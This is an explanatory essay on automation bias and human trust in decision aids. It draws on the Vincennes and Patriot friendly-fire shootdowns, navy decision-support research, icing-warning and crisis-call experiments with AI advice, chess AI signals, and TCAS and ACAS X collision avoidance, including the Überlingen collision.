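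Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. All three defended Rogers's decision given what his crew had told him. But they were judging their own service's conduct and did not have the airliner's flight recorders.

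### When the screen was wrong

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The US military concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

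The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for a missile. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although the inquiry thought they should have been limited to the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's descent met these broad criteria. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the settings needed to check it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from America, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area.

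The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. That training makes sense if the missile is real, because it gets closer with every second of delay.

Commanders responded to the accident by putting launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before they fired. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent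 missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

A military summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Each crew's report made the others "increasingly confident". The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, people acted on a track they wrongly believed was a missile. Agreement between three crews is strong evidence only if they can make different mistakes. Crews who share reports and use the same kind of equipment may repeat one error, much as the men on the Vincennes may have repeated the false altitude.

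### Rare missiles among thousands of friendly flights

During the 30 days of major combat, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged a largely automatic system to be a poor match for this ratio of more than 4,000 flights to each missile. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to only about one for every 20,000 flights, but because real missiles were so rare, these mistakes made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. This gives the system a positive predictive value of about 82%.

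Even 82% overstates the reliability of the warning that the Patriot crew saw before shooting down the Tornado. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, but the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile. The crew could infer little from those nine about how far to trust the system on a different threat.

Patriot's automatic mode was partly based on an outdated model. One of Patriot's engineers told Hawley that its firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear attack would have been hostile, but Patriot worked lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened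 some of the skills Patriot operators needed to keep track of all air traffic.

The case for automation is still strong against ballistic missiles, which may arrive too quickly or in numbers too large for people to handle. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the other as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission. That reduced the danger to aircraft, but Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more missiles came, so the war did not test the restriction.

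The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and had them practise on incidents like those of 2003. Hawley welcomed the changes but thought training was still too short. Similar errors continued in tests of software upgrades. One general had asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to believe that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably.

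### Looking again or looking elsewhere

The Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted their equipment more and looked again at the altitude on their own consoles. Less trust would probably have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew's screen was wrong. Rechecking it would not have helped, so they needed evidence from elsewhere, such as the second transponder code or a report from someone with a wider view of the airspace. Watching the aircraft's flight path for a few more seconds might also have been enough.

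The Patriot crew made one check, but it misled them. They took the lack of a transponder reply as a sign of an enemy, just as the Vincennes crew had taken the airliner's radio silence. That sign is less reliable the more often friendly aircraft fail to reply. According to the Defense Science Board, the encrypted transponder system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, so a crew with well-calibrated trust in it would have given a missing reply much less weight.

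### The navy's display for decisions under stress

The attack on the Stark and the shooting down of Flight 655 led the US Navy to begin a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, according to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris. The Stark's crew had failed to defend their ship against a real attack, and the Vincennes crew had shot down an airliner they mistook for an attacker. Making captains quicker or slower to fire would have reduced one danger but increased the other, so the programme had to help them tell a real attack from a false alarm.

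Field research found that officers in a ship's combat centre focused mainly on working out what was happening, and much less on choosing what to do. As with the fire commanders, this favoured displays that made the situation clear. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, used the Vincennes as an example of an uninformative interface, although the official inquiry had found that Aegis worked as designed. Both judgements can be right, since accurate data are of little use if a busy officer cannot see what they mean. A redesign for Aegis crews in the same work showed trends in altitude and distance on separate screens.

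The programme's researchers then built a prototype display, drawing on studies of how officers think, principles of interface design and extensive advice from experienced officers (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996, *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*). They wanted it to support two kinds of reasoning, recognition and explanation building. In the second, an officer faced with conflicting evidence looks for a story that accounts for all of it.

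The prototype had six modules:

- The track profile plotted an aircraft's altitude and distance over time, together with the reach of its weapons and the ship's. A climbing aircraft appeared as a rising line, so nobody had to remember earlier numbers to see the trend.
- A comparison with norms helped officers judge whether the aircraft was behaving like a known type.
- The basis for assessment set out the evidence that the aircraft was hostile, the evidence that it was not, and the assumptions needed to explain away whatever did not fit.
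- The response manager showed which actions were available and how much time was left for each.
- A priority list ranked the aircraft and ships that most needed attention.
- An alerts list drew attention to important changes.

Most of this advice is descriptive, although the response manager comes closer to prescriptive advice. Later experiments on icing warnings in aircraft cockpits compared the two kinds directly.

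The basis for assessment could have been especially useful on the Vincennes. Rogers knew that the ship had detected no fighter radar, but he also knew that an F-14 could fly with its radar off. It was also reasonable to assume that an attacker might use a civilian code or hide in an air corridor. Together, these assumptions made the attack theory compatible with almost any evidence against it. A list would have shown how many of them the theory required, alongside the fact that the aircraft was climbing.

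The same module would probably have been less help to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. It could have listed the missing transponder reply as evidence of a threat, and the crew had little information to weigh against it. The usefulness of such a display depends on the evidence it receives, though it might have prompted the crew to ask whether they had loaded all the codes.

### How the navy tested it

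Morrison, Kelly and colleagues first tested experienced officers on the navy's existing systems, using tense peacekeeping scenarios close to shore. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996), they concluded that those systems served the officers poorly. They then studied eight expert teams, who worked with either their usual system alone or the usual system plus the prototype decision support system. With the prototype, teams spent less time asking each other to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

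These results are encouraging because the participants were experienced officers doing something close to their real job. But eight teams is a small sample, and because the modules were tested together, it is hard to know which ones helped. Taking more defensive action is an improvement only when the threat is real. The results suggest that the display would help a crew in the same position as the Stark's, but it is less clear whether it would stop a crew from firing on an airliner.

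The false altitude on the Vincennes spread by shouting, so a better screen would also have had to compete with what the crew heard. The programme also worked on training. McCarthy and colleagues describe a self-paced trainer for use aboard ship, and *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, sets out plans to study the display and team training together.

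Ships' crews can still lose track of what is happening. In the Red Sea in 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired missiles at two American Super Hornets within about a minute. One missile hit, and that jet's crew ejected. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. The investigation, described in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

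## Icing warnings in the cockpit: describing the situation or naming the action

In *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the effects of describing a situation and suggesting an action, which the navy's tests could not separate. Twenty-seven commercial pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator while ice affected the aircraft. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had one showing what action to take.

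*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the research programme behind the experiment. Icing sensors of the time mainly detected ice, not its effect on how the aircraft flew. When an American Eagle airliner rolled out of control in icing near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, its flight recorder was logging 96 measurements, but the crew could not use them in flight. The programme wanted to feed such measurements to a neural network, a form of AI, to estimate how badly ice was affecting the aircraft. For the experiment, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice themselves, so they were testing how pilots respond to an AI's advice and not whether the AI worked.

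### Why wing ice and tail ice need opposite responses

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The smooth flow over the top breaks away and the wing loses much of its lift. Ice makes a wing stall at a shallower angle. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle, and adding power.

The tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, normally pushes the tail down to stop the nose from dropping. When the pilot lowers the flaps to land, the main wing deflects more air down onto the tailplane, which brings it closer to stalling. If an icy tailplane stalls, it stops holding the tail down and the nose drops suddenly. The pilot then has to pull back and raise the flaps, although pulling back makes a wing stall worse. Pushing the nose down and adding power can make a tail stall worse.

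Pilots can easily confuse wing icing with tailplane icing. Most tailplane icing incidents happen on the approach to landing, when pilots are busiest and the flaps are down, according to *Wx Watch Tailplane Icing*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA. Pilots often cannot see the tail, and ice on the wings is a poor guide to ice on the tail. AOPA describes a tail stall in which the wings had very little ice but the tailplane had half an inch. In a survey by Bragg's team, 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who replied said they relied mainly on sight to detect ice.

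Pilot training favours recovery from a wing stall. Flight Safety Foundation's *Understanding the Stall-recovery Procedure for Turboprop Airplanes in Icing Conditions* (2005) reported that pilots typically learned to power their way out of a stall without losing height. According to AOPA, textbooks and aircraft handbooks normally leave out recovery from a tail stall. A pilot's fast, confident response may therefore be wrong for a tail stall. This is a good reason to want an aid, but it also makes it hard for the pilot to notice when the aid is wrong.

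### What the pilots did with right and wrong advice

Each pilot flew 20 approaches: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The simulator moved and reproduced the shaking that each kind of icing causes in the airframe or the controls, so pilots had physical evidence to compare with the display. Sarter and Schroeder also varied when the icing began, how familiar it was and whether the autopilot was on. The aid was right 70% of the time.

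Either kind of advice helped pilots handle the ice when it was accurate, but when it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid. Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% when the aid was right, and 89% when it was wrong. These rates do not separate the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong advice did the most harm when it came as a command and the icing was unfamiliar.

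If those rates held across all approaches, an aid that was right 70% of the time would lead to stalls on about 39% of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to stall no more often than they did without it. These estimates are rough, partly because some approaches had no ice. Pilots might also follow a more reliable aid more readily, and so stall more often when it was wrong. Still, these pilots may have done worse overall with an imperfect aid, whereas the students in Skitka's simulator did better.

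Sarter and Schroeder concluded that descriptive displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard is stricter than the stall rates justify, since an imperfect aid can still prevent more stalls than it causes. But command displays would probably have to be more reliable than descriptive ones to break even, because wrong commands did more harm.

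### What a description leaves to the pilot

Suppose the display reads "ice on tail" when the ice is really on the wings. The pilot still has to decide what to do, and while doing so may notice that the whole airframe is shaking but the controls feel normal, which is a reason to doubt the display. If the display reads "pull back, raise flaps" instead, the pilot can obey without thinking about where the ice is. To check the command, the pilot would first have to work out the diagnosis behind it. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) calls this reasoning backward, from a recommended action to the facts that might justify it.

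This explanation fits the results, including the greater harm in unfamiliar icing. A description loses much of its advantage when a pilot has never felt a tail stall and so has no familiar pattern to compare with the display. The same is true when the autopilot masks the sensations that the pilot would notice when flying by hand.

A wrong description can also mislead people who know exactly what to do. A pilot who believes a mistaken "ice on tail" warning will pull back, which is the same mistake a wrong command would have caused. This probably explains why the descriptive display also did harm when it was wrong. In this task the location of the ice almost dictates the response, so it is striking that two displays only one mental step apart had different effects.

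Another possible explanation is that pilots found descriptions less persuasive and followed them less often, whether they were right or wrong. The richer display in the used-car experiment also affected good and bad advice alike, though it made people follow both more often. If descriptions work only by weakening the advice, they reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance.

### Biased advice on crisis calls

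A larger experiment, this time with a real AI model, gives some evidence on that possibility. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 lay people written summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to call the police if they thought he might turn violent, and otherwise send medical help. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or Black, and whether it identified him as Muslim.

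One group of participants had no AI. The others saw advice from a version of GPT-2, an early large language model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest the police much more often for Black or Muslim men. Another version treated the groups alike. Some participants saw prescriptive advice, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a descriptive message that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, or no message if the model favoured medical help.

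Participants without AI showed no significant bias. With biased prescriptive advice, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. At those odds, a clinician with a 50% chance of calling the police on a white man would have about a 61% chance of calling them on a Black man. Lay people's odds shifted by similar or larger amounts. With biased flags, neither group showed a significant disparity.

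For clinicians' decisions about Black men, the evidence that flags were safer is weaker than it sounds. The plausible range for the odds ratio was 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags, and these overlap widely. The difference is much clearer in how far participants followed the AI. The table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the AI suggested it, so 1 means that the advice had no effect:

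| | Recommendation, unbiased AI | Recommendation, biased AI | Flag, unbiased AI | Flag, biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Lay people | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Lay people did not significantly follow the flags even when the AI was unbiased, so the flags protected them from bad advice only by having little influence at all. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags to some extent and ignored the biased ones, which suggests that they used some judgement. Adam and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it suggested the police more often overall.

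The flag gave participants nearly the same information as the recommendation, since their instructions already linked violence to calling the police. Wording alone may therefore change how far people defer to an AI. But the formats differed in more than wording, because participants with prescriptive advice saw a recommendation on every call, while those with flags saw nothing when the model's output favoured medical help. Participants also did not have to hurry, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes, so the results may not apply to a dispatcher with ten seconds to decide.

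### Being told the move or told to look

In chess, researchers can measure the quality of a decision precisely, because chess programs play far better than people. For *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles, to play full games. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it indicated only that the moment was critical. In the rest, players had no help.

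Telling players the move and alerting them to pay attention both improved play, and telling them the move improved the immediate decision more. For expert players, though, the alert alone gave over 70% of the benefit of being told the move, apparently because much of their difficulty was in knowing when to think hard. Weaker players gained less from the alerts, presumably because they could look hard at a position and still not find the move.

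After being told a move, players made more mistakes on the moves that followed and took longer to decide, which Poulidis and colleagues call the "uncharted waters" effect. Players did better on the moves following an alert. One explanation is that players who were told a move stopped thinking for themselves. One participant says in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

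Another explanation is that the best move may lead to a position the player does not understand. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a program's best move assumes equally good play afterwards, which a person may not manage. When the researchers instead recommended moves that took account of how people play, weak and middling players did better. A pilot who obeys "pull back, raise flaps" could have a similar problem. The aircraft still has ice on it, and a pilot who does not know that the tail stalled might lower the flaps again.

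The chess experiment supports only part of the case for describing the situation. The alert "This moment is critical" is even less informative than "ice on tail", since it does not describe the situation. The AI's advice was also highly accurate, so the experiment shows a downside of following good commands but cannot show whether alerts protect people from bad ones.

### When a description is too slow or too little

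Bragg and colleagues accept that descriptive advice takes longer to use. They suggest that commands may be better when a pilot must respond at once, even if some will be wrong, and descriptions when a wrong action would be very serious or there is more time. But a stall close to the ground requires an immediate response and a wrong action would be very serious, so their rule doesn't settle which display to use. The case for speed is clearer with pilots' collision warnings, which are commands that crews must obey.

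For an expert who recognises the situation, as Klein's fire officers usually did, the delay may be small. A trained dispatcher who reads "probable cardiac arrest" does not need to deliberate about compressions. A novice may be unable to use the description at all. According to AOPA, even a qualified pilot may never have learned how to recover from a tail stall. For that pilot, "ice on tail" identifies the problem but not how to respond.

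A display could give both the diagnosis and the action. Sarter and Schroeder did not test such a display, although researchers have since tested trauma displays with and without recommendations. Zhang and colleagues tested a combination with 32 professional pilots who had to choose an airport after an emergency kept them from reaching their destination. One version of the system recommended airports once the emergency began. Another gave no recommendations but pointed out possible problems, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A third did both, and a fourth had no AI.

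The running hints helped pilots consider things that the system did not cover, and pilots decided faster with both hints and recommendations. By the time a recommendation appeared, they already knew something about the airports. Choosing an airport allows more time than recovering from a stall, so the combination might not work as well in a sudden emergency. Of these experiments, only the icing study put experts under severe time pressure with advice that was sometimes wrong, and it had just nine pilots in each group.

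Icing often gives some warning, however. Bragg and colleagues planned a display to show how ice developed over time. If it showed ice building up on the tail ten minutes before landing, the pilot could look up the recovery procedure, turn off the autopilot to feel the controls, and choose to land with less flap. If the tail then stalled and the display read "pull back", the pilot would already have a good idea whether to believe it.

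## Collision warnings: why pilots are told to obey the machine

The icing experiment gave good reasons to distrust commands from an aid that may be wrong. Yet airline pilots must obey the airborne collision avoidance system almost without exception, even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. The system issues commands to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft gets dangerously close. The usual version, TCAS II, uses fixed rules, not AI, and always gives the same output for the same inputs.

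### From transponder reply to command

About once a second, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out each one's distance, direction and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left until the two aircraft are nearest to each other. Engineers chose time rather than distance because a fighter jet five miles away leaves a pilot much less time than a light aircraft at the same distance.

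If that time is short and the aircraft are also close in altitude, or soon will be, the pilots hear "Traffic, traffic". This first alert is descriptive advice. It prompts them to look for the other aircraft and prepare, and the rules forbid them to manoeuvre because of it. If the danger continues, they hear prescriptive advice such as "Climb, climb". EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation, gives the standard warning times before the closest approach:

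| Altitude | First alert | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above the ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 ft above the ground to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

Nearer the ground, pilots get only the first alert, 20 seconds ahead. A sudden manoeuvre by either aircraft can shorten any of these times.

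To choose a direction, TCAS projects what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute after taking five seconds to react. It normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, and then the mildest manoeuvre that makes the gap big enough. It also sends a message such as "do not pass above" to the other aircraft, whose TCAS must then choose the opposite direction. If both systems choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed order of priority makes one of them reverse.

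### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was working alone because his colleague was resting, a practice their employer had tolerated for years. He noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart.

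*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders, radio recordings and TCAS data. When the first alert sounded, the aircraft were 9.9 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 miles per second, which left about 49 seconds. TCAS issued its commands at 7.1 miles, with about 35 seconds left. It had therefore given both the alert and the commands on time.

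| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent |
| 34 | | Crew switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
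| 13 | | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |

Three seconds after the collision warning system told the Tupolev's crew to climb, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the command. The instructor in command replied that the air traffic controller was "guiding us down". The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

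The Tupolev crew had understandable reasons for following the controller. He had spoken first, they had already begun to obey him, and he then urgently repeated his instruction. They may also have assumed that he could see the whole situation. But he did not know about either TCAS command. When he repeated his instruction, he said the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, although its crew had begun to descend about five seconds earlier. He also told the Tupolev crew to look to their right, when the Boeing was on their left.

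TCAS had a similar weakness. The version on both aircraft could reverse a command that was not working, except when the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude as they descended. The Boeing's crew therefore kept getting commands that made sense only if the Tupolev climbed. The next version, 7.1, checks whether each aircraft is following its command. If one is not, TCAS can reverse the command to the other.

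A very similar conflict had occurred over Japan 17 months earlier. A controller told a Boeing 747 to descend while TCAS commanded a climb. The crew obeyed the controller, and the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS commanded. Both crews swerved at the last moment, injuring 100 people but avoiding a collision that could have killed 677.

### What the rules said, and what they say now

The BFU found the rules of 2002 incomplete and partly contradictory. Germany's published guidance said that pilots should follow a TCAS command unless they could see the other aircraft and decided they did not need to change course, and that they should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Read strictly, this ruled out the Tupolev's descent. But the Boeing crew's manuals differed in how firmly they stated the same rule. Their company's operations manual said a pilot should never manoeuvre against a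 command, while Boeing's training manual said only that doing so was "not recommended".

According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the ambiguity began with the rules of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, which national regulators and manufacturers interpreted differently. The German guidance also told controllers not to contradict a TCAS command once a pilot had reported it. This guidance could not help at Überlingen, because the Boeing crew reported their TCAS command ten seconds after the Tupolev crew had accepted the second instruction to descend.

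The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing pilots had practised responding to TCAS commands in a simulator, and the captain had done so again a week before the accident. The Tupolev operator's programme had 40 hours of theory and eight hours of practical training aboard an aircraft on the ground. Having rehearsed the response probably made it easier for the Boeing pilots to act at once.

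ICAO's rules now require pilots to respond immediately to a TCAS command, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbid them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A pilot who receives a conflicting instruction answers "Unable, TCAS RA", where RA stands for resolution advisory, the official name for a command. Once a pilot reports a command, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Pilots may still disobey a command if following it would endanger the aircraft, and ICAO leaves the captain full authority to choose the best way to avoid a collision.

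### The argument for obedience

The case for this rule has four premises, which are usually true but can fail: TCAS has fresher data than the controller, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate, one pilot's override can endanger everyone else, and nobody has time to check.

TCAS updates its data every second, whereas a controller may be looking at older altitudes, according to ICAO's manual. But TCAS only has data on where aircraft are and how they are moving, not on what their pilots intend. If one aircraft is climbing quickly towards 35,000 feet and another is flying level at 36,000, the controller knows that the first will stop climbing, but TCAS may treat the climbing aircraft as a threat. TCAS issues most of its commands in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off, and pilots and controllers often consider these commands unnecessary.

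The data can also be wrong. When two military aircraft with older transponders fly close together, their replies can overlap and give TCAS a false altitude. Technicians testing a transponder on the ground can create a "ghost" aircraft. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. In 2006 a business jet's transponder stopped working over Brazil without its crew realising. TCAS therefore gave the pilots no command to follow, and the jet collided with an airliner, killing 154 people.

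Coordination works only if both aircraft have a working system that can issue commands. In busy European airspace, TCAS was out of service on about 1.4% of flights, and crews had left it in a mode without commands on another 0.6%, probably mostly by mistake. A working TCAS can still issue commands to avoid such an aircraft, but nothing stops the other pilot from manoeuvring in the same direction. In rare cases, climbing to avoid one aircraft can also create a conflict with a third.

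This case differs from the earlier ones mainly in the danger to others. An icing warning concerns one aircraft, so a pilot who wrongly overrides it endangers only the people on board. A pilot who overrides TCAS may move into the path of another aircraft whose crew is relying on that pilot to comply. EUROCONTROL warns that ignoring a coordinated command can leave the other aircraft worse protected than if the first had no TCAS. Drivers keep to one side of the road for much the same reason, because a driver who switched sides at will would be dangerous even if usually right about when to do it. This reason for obeying is weaker when the other aircraft has no TCAS, and the reversals in version 7.1 reduce the harm from an override but don't remove it.

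Pilots also have little time. They should start responding to a first command within five seconds, and to a reversed or strengthened one within two and a half. Looking out of the window is an unreliable check, because a pilot may see the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path, particularly at night. The direction the traffic display shows for another aircraft can be wrong by up to 30 degrees. More time would not necessarily help. The Tupolev crew discussed the approaching Boeing for more than a minute and a half before the first alert, but could not have known that it was about to descend.

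Other systems check for some dangers on the pilots' behalf, so there is time to take those dangers into account. Obeying a command to descend could be disastrous close to a mountain, so warnings about terrain, wind shear and stalling take priority over TCAS. TCAS also stops issuing commands to descend when the aircraft is less than about 1,100 feet above the ground, and stops issuing any commands below about 1,000 feet. But jamming or faking satellite navigation signals can set off a false terrain warning on an aircraft cruising high above any mountain. TCAS then cancels its commands and gives no new ones until ten seconds after the terrain warning ends.

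These premises justify obedience only because obeying a false command usually does far less harm than ignoring a real one. A pilot who obeys an unnecessary command levels off early or moves a few hundred feet, while a pilot who ignores a necessary one may hit another aircraft. The Patriot crews faced the opposite imbalance, so the instruction to trust the system and act fast, which can be sensible in an airliner, can be deadly in a missile battery.

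Pilots also have little chance to develop expert intuition about these commands. In a year of European radar data, TCAS issued one about every 7,250 flight hours. The Boeing's captain had flown 851 hours in the year before the accident. At that rate, a pilot would get a command about once every eight and a half years, and would rarely learn whether it had been necessary. EUROCONTROL says pilots cannot judge this at the time because it requires later analysis of the data.

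In a European simulation study, TCAS II version 7.1 cut the risk of collision to 4.9% of what it would have been without the system. The simulation left out problems such as poor transponder data. EUROCONTROL considers pilots' responses the single most important influence on how well TCAS performs.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots follow TCAS commands correctly only about half the time, according to EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide. The guide uses radar data from the late 2010s, covering about nine million flight hours and 1,242 initial commands. The analysis left out commands that lasted less than eight seconds or required no change. Pilots were correctly following 55% of the remaining commands after eight seconds, and still only 54% after 12 seconds.

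The other 45% includes pilots who responded too weakly, went further than the command required, did nothing, or moved the opposite way, so it does not measure how often pilots overrode TCAS. A pilot who climbs too slowly is still trying to obey and may still avoid a collision, whereas descending when TCAS commands a climb may cause one. A single compliance rate does not show these large differences in danger.

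Some pilots disobey because they give priority to the controller's instructions, as the Tupolev crew did. Others believe they can see the other aircraft and that it will pass safely. The many unnecessary commands probably encourage disobedience, much as false alarms led people to neglect automation in Parasuraman and Riley's account. Pilots may also fear that regulators will later question them for leaving an assigned altitude, according to American guidance quoted by Flight Safety Foundation.

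Sometimes pilots try to obey but misunderstand the command. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to make pilots climb or descend more slowly. The phrase did not specify which way to adjust, and some pilots increased their vertical speed instead. One study found 15 such opposite responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". The new command sometimes requires a bigger change than necessary, but it is much harder to misunderstand.

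Another solution is to have the autopilot follow the TCAS command while the pilots monitor it, as some Airbus aircraft can do. This removes the pilots' delay and the risk that they respond wrongly, but a false command also takes effect without anyone deciding to follow it.

### ACAS X: advice computed in advance

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, has funded a successor called ACAS X since 2009. The version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, gives pilots similar commands, but it chooses them by looking up the best action in a large table of numbers instead of applying rules that engineers wrote by hand.

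The designers used computers to produce the table before the system flew. They started with a probabilistic model of how aircraft move during encounters, and assigned a large penalty to a collision and much smaller penalties to an unnecessary command or a change of direction. They then used dynamic programming to calculate the expected penalty for each possible action in each situation, taking into account what might happen next and how the system could still respond. The table covers the time to closest approach, the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, and any command already in force.

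In flight, ACAS Xa never has perfect information about where the aircraft are. It therefore assigns a probability to each possible situation and chooses the action with the lowest average cost:

expected cost of an action = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × cost of the action in it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another aircraft has a 5% chance of continuing towards you and will otherwise level off. Giving no command carries a penalty of 0 if it levels off and 1,000 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 50. Giving a command carries a penalty of 10 if it levels off and 20 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 10.5. The system chooses the lower expected penalty and gives the command. If the chance of the aircraft continuing is only 0.5%, the expected penalty is 5 without a command and about 10 with one, so the system gives no command. The real system also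 adds penalties for current conditions, such as being close to the ground.

Whether ACAS Xa counts as AI depends on the definition. A computer worked out its table of decisions using a method common in AI research, but the system does not learn during flight and, like TCAS, always gives the same output for the same inputs. The table could still become outdated if aircraft began to fly in ways that the designers' model did not cover.

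In the European simulations, ACAS Xa reduced commands from 1,624 to 638 over 12 million flight hours and cut the remaining collision risk from 4.9% to between 3.7% and 4.2%. Its advantage over TCAS was largest, at about 47%, when one pilot did not follow a command, which matters a great deal because pilots often respond badly. Fewer unnecessary commands may also make pilots more willing to obey, though the simulations could not test that. ACAS Xa did slightly worse than TCAS in some encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, and more often gave a command less than five seconds after the first alert.

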